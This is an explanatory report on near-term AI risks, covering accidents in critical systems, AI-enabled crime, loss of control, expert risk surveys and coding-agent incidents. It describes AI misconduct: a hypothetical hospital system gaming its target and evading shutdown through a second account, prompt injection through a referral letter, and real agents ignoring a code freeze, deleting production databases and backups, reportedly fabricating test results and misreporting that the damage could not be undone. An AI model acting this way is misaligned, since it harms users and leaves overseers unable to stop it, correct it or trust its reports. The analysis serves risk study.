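# Accidents in critical systems and AI-enabled crime: the near-term AI risks experts want prepared for

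## Critical-system accidents, AI-enabled crime and loss of control defined

Hospitals, banks, power companies and software firms now use artificial intelligence (AI), and so do criminals. This use already causes two kinds of harm, and experts who rank AI risks tend to place both high. A critical-system accident is unintended harm to a system whose failure endangers lives or basic services (electricity, water, transport, health care, payments, widely used computing services), caused at least partly by an AI system's error or breakdown, or by a well-meaning operator's misuse of it. AI-enabled crime is crime in which the offender uses AI to commit the offence, or to make it cheaper, larger or more convincing. Much public argument about AI concerns a different danger, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

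The cause sets these apart, whatever the size of the damage and wherever it falls. A single hospital could suffer all of them.

Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to work out drug doses from patients' records. A software update switches body weights from kilograms to pounds, but the system still reads them as kilograms. It therefore treats a 70-kilogram patient as weighing 154 kilograms and more than doubles the dose. This is an accident because nobody intended it, and it would still be one if a nurse had caused it by typing the weights into the wrong box.

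Suppose a fraudster uses AI to copy a finance director's voice from a recorded speech, then calls the accounts office and has a supplier's payment sent to a new bank account. This is AI-enabled crime rather than an accident, because the AI worked exactly as its user wanted. More reliable software would have made the fraud easier.

In an example of loss of control, the hospital gives an AI system the job of cutting waiting times and lets it edit the bed records. The system marks patients as discharged while they are still on the ward, because that lowers the figure it was told to reduce. Staff withdraw its access, but it carries on through a second account that it set up earlier, and they cannot find a way to halt it. If they had been able to switch the system off and correct the records, this would have been a malfunction, which belongs with the accidents. *International AI Safety Report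 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, uses a stricter definition. It reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and treats the unwanted behaviour of present systems separately. Under the plainer definition above, the hospital has lost control of its bed system even if the supplier manages to shut it down a week later.

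### Where the categories come from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an influential definition of an accident as a case where a system built and deployed to meet a designer's intended objective produces harmful and unexpected results. They wanted to move the discussion from superintelligent machines, which they thought invited speculation, to faults that engineers could study by experiment. Their running example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, or disables its own vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess. The second fault, which they called reward hacking, is also how the hospital's bed system began to go wrong.

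The 2016 definition of accidents includes cases that later authors separate. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues distinguish mistakes, in which the AI system did not know that its outputs would do harm, from misalignment, in which it knowingly goes against the developer's intent. In their example of a mistake, an AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a power cut because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The distinction depends heavily on what "knowingly" means, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they use a very expansive notion of what it means to know something. There is good reason to define loss of control by whether operators can stop a system, since that is easier to establish than what the system knew.

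Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This covers more than crime, since it includes surveillance and propaganda by governments. They reasoned that AI would lower the cost of attacks that used to need skilled labour, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and attacks that are better tailored to their victims and harder to trace. They excluded dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as companies cutting corners on safety to keep up with each other.

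Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, took up those dangers. They objected that dividing risks into accidents and misuse focuses only on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system behaves in unintended ways. They gave the example of Europe's railways in 1914. The interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one contested reading this helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. In the hospital, the last step was a mix-up of units. Before that, a manager may have dropped the testing of updates because the department was short of staff and a rival hospital had boasted of its savings, and correcting the units would not change any of those conditions.

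The objection is strong on remedies but weaker against the classification, because such pressures can contribute to an accident, a fraud or a runaway system. Shah and colleagues gave structural risks their own category, but warned that their categories overlap and do not cover everything. The overlap can be partly measured. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them by who caused the harm (a human or an AI system), whether it was intended, and when it arose. For 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was either unclear or an interaction between the two.

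Calling a disaster an accident also does not mean that nobody is to blame. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant understood the original complaint to be that disasters caused by negligence are not really accidents. Rohin Shah replied that people speak of accidents involving a faulty airliner and still blame the manufacturer. That seems right for products, and the hospital's patients could reasonably sue.

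Some publications classify risks by what is harmed instead of by cause. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Chinese and international contributors, counts a malicious attack on AI embedded in infrastructure as a "critical system risk", together with errors and breakdowns, whereas a classification by cause would count it as a crime. Anyone comparing totals from different sources has to check which classification each source uses.

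### AI agents and permission to act

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. A tool is anything the system can operate, such as a search engine, a database, an email account or the controls of a pump. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products, counts a system as an agent only if it reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction and can change its surroundings, not just converse.

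*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, distinguished an agent's autonomy, or how far it can go without outside direction, from its action space, the set of actions open to it. The agent's tools determine its action space, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system. A hospital therefore cannot judge the danger from the name of the model it has bought. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control, considering how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can access, and what it has authority to do.

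If the dosing system only recommends doses, a pharmacist sees the doubled dose and may stop it, so harm requires a second error by someone else. If the system can program the infusion pumps, the first error is enough to cause harm, and it repeats for every patient until somebody notices. Amodei and colleagues made this distinction in 2016, between systems that output a recommendation and systems with direct control, which can cause harms that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

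An AI system that only gives advice still carries risk because of automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A pharmacist who approves 400 suggestions a day, nearly all of them correct, may in effect be letting the system act on its own.

Permissions matter for the other classes of harm too. An outsider can turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will process, a technique known as prompt injection. If instructions hidden in a referral letter make the hospital's own agent send patient files to a stranger, the cause is criminal even though the agent belongs to the victim. The bed system could open a second account only because someone had left it with permission to open accounts.

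### Common-cause failure and fallback

Suppose a hospital keeps a second pump in case the first fails. If each pump fails independently on one day in a hundred, both fail on the same day once in 10,000 days. But if one failure in ten comes from something the pumps share, such as the software that sets their doses, the shared fault alone disables both pumps on one day in a thousand. A double failure is then about eleven times as likely. Adding a third pump with the same software hardly helps, because the shared fault would disable it too.

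In a common-cause failure, many units fail at the same time because they share a component, supplier, model or fallback. IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces the wording of technical standards, adds that the failures must not be consequences of one another. If a power cut stops the water pumps and the loss of water then stops dialysis, that is a cascade. The distinction matters because breaking the links between systems limits a cascade but does nothing about a flaw that every unit already contains. Once a system has enough spares, most of the remaining risk comes from what the spares have in common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a summary of its work on reactor events between 1980 and 1995, observed that common causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems.

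Buying the spare from a different AI company may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known answers. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are two likely reasons.

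The figure is hard to interpret because an event that surprises everybody will make all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, whether or not they share a flaw, and because some of the answers were probably in some models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one thinks independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one picks. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence either way on whether AI agents already in use have correlated failures. The hospital cannot use a correlation on forecasting questions to estimate how often two models would miss the same wrong dose, but the correlation is a reason to measure that rate on its own cases before treating a second model as a safeguard.

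A fallback is what a system does, or whom it calls on, when its normal way of working fails. The World Internet Conference lists human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback (a return to an earlier state) and shutdown. Which of them is safe depends on the equipment. The hospital can shut down its bed system and lose an afternoon's work, but it cannot safely shut down its ventilators. Human takeover requires enough people who still know how to do the job. Three pharmacists can calculate doses by hand for one ward, but if the software that every ward uses fails, they have to do it for the whole hospital at once, and the fallback fails too.

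### Near-term risks and how to rank them

A near-term risk is a harm already occurring, or expected within about five years, with AI of the kind now in use or close to release. Five years is a common horizon, used by Brundage and colleagues (2018) and by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The term refers only to timing, so a near-term harm can be large. For example, a dosing fault in every hospital that uses one supplier could occur next month and kill a great many people. Loss of control can also be near-term, if systems close to release are capable of it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that dividing AI research into near-term and long-term conflates four separate dimensions and describes the real disagreements badly.

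The usual way to rank risks is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then devote effort in proportion to the expected harm. Suppose that each year the hospital has a 50% chance of losing $200,000 to voice fraud and a 0.1% chance of a dosing failure that costs $100 million. The expected loss from each is $100,000 a year, so the method ranks them equally.

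Few hospital managers would treat a fatal dosing fault and a payment fraud as equally serious. The bank may recover the money if the accounts office reports the fraud quickly, but nobody can reverse a death, and the dosing fault might spread through every ward before anyone has time to meet about it. The World Internet Conference tries to capture such differences by rating risks on two scales. Urgency covers how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences cover how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The scales have no numerical thresholds, so two careful readers could rate the same risk differently. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed dollar cost would be no more objective, especially for loss of control, where people dispute the probability.

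Rankings also depend on how researchers define the categories. Saeri and colleagues use one category for people who use AI as a weapon and another, "dangerous capabilities", for harm that could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. Readers cannot tell from a high score for the second category which of those causes the raters feared.

Multiplying probability by severity also leaves out whether preparation would help. The same effort reduces some risks by a larger proportion than others, which undermines the case for spending in proportion to expected harm. For example, requiring the accounts office to ring back on a known number before changing bank details costs almost nothing and would stop the voice fraud described above. The sources differ on how much can be done about accidents. Shah and colleagues hold that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce AI mistakes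 drastically, as it has human ones, and they set mistakes aside partly for that reason. Bengio and colleagues report that no combination of current methods delivers the reliability that critical domains require.

Both can be true, because several of the measures that Shah and colleagues recommend are outside the model: checking actions before they take effect, introducing AI gradually, and keeping it away from the most extreme stakes. But their comparison with human error is weak in one respect, because two copies of one model may well make the same mistake on the same night, which two doctors seldom do. The hospital may benefit more from a hard limit on any dose the system can order, and a trial on one ward before the rest, than from a better model.

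## What surveys of AI experts put first

The record of AI disasters is too short to calculate probabilities from, so researchers who want to rank the risks usually ask experts. One of the most detailed attempts is a June 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons.

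### The panel and its questions

The 272 panel members came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds they could see charts of the panel's answers and read one another's comments. They considered 24 risks from the repository that Slattery and colleagues compiled, but each expert rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. 34 experts said they knew about environmental harm, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 163 for lack of transparency.

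MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study at MIT, has published the main question. For each risk, experts had to judge "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, and they answered by spreading 100 points over five levels. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Three of the ten bear most directly on accidents and crime:

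| Level | Deaths and injuries | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Brief local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | A city-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | $1 million to $100 million |
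| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Several countries without power | $100 billion or more |

MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the highest severity level any of those harms reached. Fraud that cost $100 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Most accidents in critical systems fall well below that level. A citywide power cut counts as minor if nobody dies and the losses stay small. A dosing fault that killed 90 hospital patients would count as substantial, two levels below catastrophe.

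Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after testing the questions on six experts, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, a claim they base on an estimate of the cost of cybercrime. The change left a gap between levels, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any of them. They also concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

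It is also unclear whether experts were supposed to picture a single disaster or add up five years of harm. One panel member, writing about discrimination by AI systems, thought that even with pragmatic measures it would be hard to keep the cost under $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. An expert who reasoned this way about fraud could count millions of ordinary thefts as one catastrophe.

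The researchers also calculate each risk's average severity by multiplying the number of each severity level, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), by its probability and adding the results. In the worked example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has a 20% chance of causing negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, so it scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. Very different risks can have the same score, so an emergency planner would also want to know the probabilities behind it. A risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm scores 3.5. So does one with a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 35% severe, 30% substantial, 5% minor and 10% negligible.

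### What the panel rated highest

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes both misuse and accidents. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for misalignment, defined as AI systems acting in conflict with ethical standards or human goals, fell from about 17% to 9%.

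Fraud and scams ranked lower, as did lack of capability or robustness, the category for AI systems that fail to perform reliably. Neither was among the five risks with the highest average severity, or among the five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigations: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The panel put no risk below 5%, so its estimates for fraud and unreliability were each between 5% and 10% over five years, even if governments and firms make a reasonable effort to mitigate them. Even 5% is a high chance of harm on that scale, if the estimates are right.

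The order of the top five risks means little because their scores are so close. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing one another) all had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information, in fifth place, had 3.44. The 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is 15.1% to 27.5%, which overlaps the intervals of the other four.

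An average of 21% may also differ from what a typical expert believed, since four experts at 5% and one at 85% would produce the same figure. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's sharpest disagreements about severity were over the chance of catastrophe, and that members found it harder to agree on risks with no history, such as misalignment. On misalignment, some members doubted that AI systems have goals at all. The panel also answered before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and some members might answer differently now.

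Press coverage made the result sound deadlier than it was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that might leave millions dead. But an expert who expected $100 billion of damage from hacking, and no deaths, would have assigned points to the same level of harm as one who expected a pandemic. The panel did not separately estimate deaths or the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens. Adding up the percentages would not give that chance, because the same events could cause several of the catastrophes.

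A bigger difficulty is that the panel never rated critical-system accidents or AI-enabled crime as separate categories. Accidents are spread over several of the 24 risks. Lack of robustness covers failures in critical applications, overreliance covers unsuitable use of AI in a medical emergency, and multi-agent risks include cascading failures. Crime is also split up and mixed with other things. The fraud category includes students' plagiarism. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf tool and a government building autonomous weapons, so the 21% is not an estimate for crime alone. In a 2019 exercise that ranked only AI crimes, experts put impersonation first. The study is decent evidence that experts fear deliberate attacks, but weaker evidence that they put accidents first, because no single category covered accidents.

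### Why overreliance ranked both 8th and 20th

Besides rating severity, all the experts could choose up to three risks that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality had 21.6% each. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have had 12.5%, so even the highest figure is only about twice the level expected by chance.

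Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th on this list but 20th for severity. Only respondents who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, but anyone could pick it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may consider things that the severity scale does not fully capture.

The scale itself probably accounts for some of the gap, since the category includes emotional dependence on AI and weakened social ties, and none of the ten kinds of harm fits these well. An expert who sees overreliance every week may also reasonably name it as a concern while believing that it will never kill a million people. This suggests that a ranking by worst outcome will tend to give a low place to the everyday lapses from which accidents often start. When it announced the study, the University of Queensland (2026) reported the experts'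 concern that overreliance, false information and fraud could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe.

Different specialists rated different risks, and this affects the whole severity ranking, which compares weapons specialists' view of weapons with fraud specialists' view of fraud. The top-three question avoids this problem, and weapons and cyberattacks came first there too, so that category's high position is the most secure result in the study.

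### Which sectors the panel thought vulnerable

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, on a five-point scale. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. According to MIT Sloan, study co-author Peter Slattery attributed the information sector's exposure to the flow of content and data, national security's to cyberattacks and hostile actors' use of AI, and finance's partly to fraud. The panel rated finance as highly vulnerable to both fraud and failures of AI systems. Health care had a median rating of 4 for overreliance, because medical failures hurt people immediately.

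MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, so it doesn't show how experts see electricity or water in particular. The study took its sectors from a standard North American classification and merged some of them. As a result, a vulnerable power grid gets the same rating as a fairly safe furniture store, and telecommunications and data processing share a sector with publishing and film. The study reasonably concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI enters their important decisions, but a government can't use the ratings to decide which utility to inspect first.

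The panel also rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable of the groups involved in AI. It rated the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. That rating measures how much the suppliers themselves would suffer. What matters for common-cause failure is how many others would suffer if a supplier failed, which the rating does not measure.

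### Self-selection and the forecasters' lower estimates

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people found through their own database and referrals, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 panel members came through targeted outreach or a public form that anyone could use to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well worry about it more than colleagues who don't respond. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine members worked at a frontier AI company.

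The eligibility rules may have mattered as much as enthusiasm. Members needed at least two years in a role such as AI research, AI governance or AI policy, or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. An engineer with 30 years in a grid control room would not have qualified on that experience alone, nor would a detective who investigates payment fraud. The panel knows a great deal about AI, but the chance that an AI error blacks out a region depends just as much on the region's circuit breakers.

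Forecasters, meaning people chosen for or tested on the accuracy of their predictions, give far lower estimates than the panel. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's 21% is 60 times the top of that range. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different definitions, since one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths and their study set it at one million. They add that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, and that only specialists know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks.

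The reply about definitions is good because it explains why the numbers should differ, although it can't be used to calculate by how much. The comparison with forecasting platforms is weaker. It relies on a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses, which is a much lower bar for deaths and a higher one for money. "Within an order of magnitude" would also allow a true figure of around 2%, and a finance ministry would plan quite differently for 2% and for 21%. The panel's specialist knowledge is a reason to trust its ranking of risks, but rather less of a reason to trust its percentages. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and they describe their own figures as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, which seems the best way to use them.

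### What other surveys asked

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by Responsible AI UK. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype.

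Karanam presents this as a corrective to stories about extinction, and it probably does correct the impression they give of what occupies researchers. But the result depends heavily on which headings one adds up. A further 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI, 2.0% advanced AI in general, and 1.0% the disempowerment of humans. Together with existential risk, these come to at most about 10%, since some answers fall under more than one heading. That is close to the share for malicious use.

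The survey also cannot separate accidents from crime. Karanam defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, which sounds like an operator's mistake, yet the sample answer in the results table describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". The article acknowledges that few respondents specified who would misuse AI or how. This may be why fraud accounts for only 0.9%, since a researcher thinking of voice scams could easily have written "bad actors" instead. Worries about performance, including errors and lack of robustness, account for 4.0%.

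The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can believe that misalignment has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about something likelier. The UK question set no time limit and specified no scale of harm. It also went to people who build and study AI, whereas the Delphi panel consisted of people who study its risks.

An older survey shows that wording can change the answers considerably, even within one group. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median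 was 10%. The second figure should be smaller, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. In the same survey, more than half the respondents said that each of six scenarios, including false information and authoritarian control, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

### The World Internet Conference's ratings

The World Internet Conference used a different method for its November 2026 ranking. A writing group assessed five areas of risk using model evaluations, incident records, and the judgements of experts and institutions. It concluded that three were the most pressing: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and critical systems. The other two were slow changes to society, such as effects on employment and education, and catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

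The evidence behind the three pressing areas is uneven. For misuse and crime, the World Internet Conference finds many incidents, rapid growth and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. For information integrity, it finds that false content continues to spread and that detection methods are unreliable. For critical systems, it points to more high-risk deployments and a rising risk of failure, misjudgement and overreliance, with harm increasing. This evidence is mostly about exposure, and a count of actual accidents would be more convincing. For catastrophic risks, it says the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion, but that actual harms are emerging.

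The incident counts also call for caution. They come from an OECD database that collects media reports and sorts them automatically. It holds about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than that for the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns that growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents, because coverage and collection methods affect the number of records. Journalists also became much more interested in AI over this period.

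The assessment is based on expert judgement, but nobody counted votes, and it is not presented as each contributor's position. It leaves out military uses, which the Delphi panel included under weapons. It is also not wholly independent of the Delphi study, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme that produced it and is an author of the Delphi paper, and Malcolm Murray and Tom David are listed in both. The agreement between the two exercises about crime is still informative, because one relied on forecasts and the other largely on past events.

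In October and November 2026, AI executives and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of neural networks, publicly warned of an attack or a blackout. Executives may know things that survey panels don't, because they see models before release. But they also have products to sell and regulators to influence, and the press is more likely to quote someone who predicts a blackout than someone who expects none. A few prominent people are also not a representative sample of experts. Their warnings are a good reason to ask them for details, but should not raise the percentages above.

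### Whether worried experts want preparation

The Delphi study's ranking of worries does not by itself show which risks to prepare for because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, they did not ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how hard each risk would be to reduce.

In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, the experts' average severity rating fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and their estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell by over two fifths. The panel therefore expected sensible efforts to help. But the scenario stipulated that these efforts would be cost-effective, so the answers are not evidence that they would be. It also didn't specify what the efforts were, so one expert may have imagined tests of models before release, another a law on liability, and a third better backups in hospitals.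 The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering people with numbers, and they accept that this added noise. They also point out that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce.

For nearly all the risks, experts gave median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility was defined partly as how far an organisation should lead or begin efforts to deal with a risk, so the panel evidently did want somebody to act. Several comments identified the companies that build the models as the best place to intervene. These comments support prevention at the source, but offer little evidence on whether a water company should train its staff to run the pumps by hand.

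The researchers drew the stronger conclusions themselves. MIT writes that experts "point to" three implications: stronger controls, enforceable rules, and international coordination with structural reform. The study did not ask the panel to choose between such policies. In the University of Queensland's announcement, Slattery argued that competition gives AI companies and governments little incentive to slow down, so laws and treaties may become necessary. His argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on the panel's percentages.

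Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Two of the guidelines they cite concern dams, where engineers can inspect the wall and study past failures. Applying the same limit to an average of opinions is harder to justify than it looks, but a regulator who waited for equally good data on AI might not get it until after the first disaster.

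The survey that comes closest to asking about preparation for accidents is reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how important it was to manage various issues, and preventing the failure of critical AI systems ranked among the top five. Unlike the Delphi study, their survey named critical systems directly. But the researchers answered before ChatGPT existed, and they too rated importance, not whether any particular safeguard works. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations for effectiveness and practicality. Until that is done, past system failures provide better evidence of what preparation can achieve.

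## Coding agents and failures of live software

Programmers were among the first to let AI agents act with little supervision, so some of the most detailed accounts of agents doing damage come from software companies. A coding agent writes software and can usually run commands on its user's computer or in the cloud. Software teams normally test changes on a development version that no customer sees, then move them to the live version, known as production. An agent with access to production can do harm before anyone has tested its work.

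### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds apps from plain-language requests. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, he spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning make no more changes. When he came back, the agent had erased the database, which, according to Dhaka Stream, held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

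Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's replies on 18 July. SFist (2025) reported that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", said it had "panicked", and admitted ignoring an instruction to show him every proposed change first. These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is true. The word "panicked" also doesn't identify what led the agent to run the command. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

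The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and Replit recovered the data. Most of this story comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, wrote that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database, though Masad confirmed that it did.

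The freeze had been only an instruction in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit then separated development databases from production ones, as the World Internet Conference notes. An agent confined to a development copy can still disobey, but its user loses only the copy. Although the agent acted against its instructions, people could stop it and repair the damage, so this was an accident, whereas the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test a year later was a loss of control.

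### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The facts are harder to establish for an interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to TechRadar's summary of that report, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the interruption lasted 13 hours. One source said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the agent's reported action was to "delete and re-create the environment" in which the service ran.

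Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the failure affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and only in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false. According to CRN, Amazon also said that the region was in mainland China, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

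These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but disputes whether they were to blame. Someone had given a role (a set of permissions) too much access, and according to the press account, the agent then used that access destructively. Either error might have been harmless without the other. Amazon's defence would not rule out a critical-system accident, since a well-meaning operator can cause one by misusing AI. The small scale of the failure is a better reason not to call it one, because few people depend on a spending report. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the missing safeguard was a second person's approval. TechRadar says that Amazon never published its internal report, and the AI Incident Database files the competing accounts together without choosing between them.

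### PocketOS and the missing hospital cases

A 2026 failure at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, is better documented because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, described it publicly. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its attached backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours.

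Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it found a token, a stored credential that works like a password, on the user's machine. Railway offers several levels of access, down to a single project, but this token covered everything in the account. The agent used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried out deletions immediately. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The command also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletion of backups.

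Railway has an interest in the story, since the same post promotes its AI agent. But Railway also concedes faults in its product, which makes the post more credible, and Tom's Hardware interpreted the post as Railway admitting some culpability.

None of these failures endangered anybody, and no well-documented case has come to light in which a coding agent's mistake disrupted a hospital, a utility or an emergency service. That is only mildly reassuring, because such cases could easily go unrecorded. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), and a hospital whose records system went down might never learn that a programmer at its supplier had used an agent. The cases are better evidence of how such an accident could happen than of how often it does. It could happen when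 an agent has more access than its task needs and can run a destructive command that takes effect at once, without anyone else's approval.

### How small error rates add up

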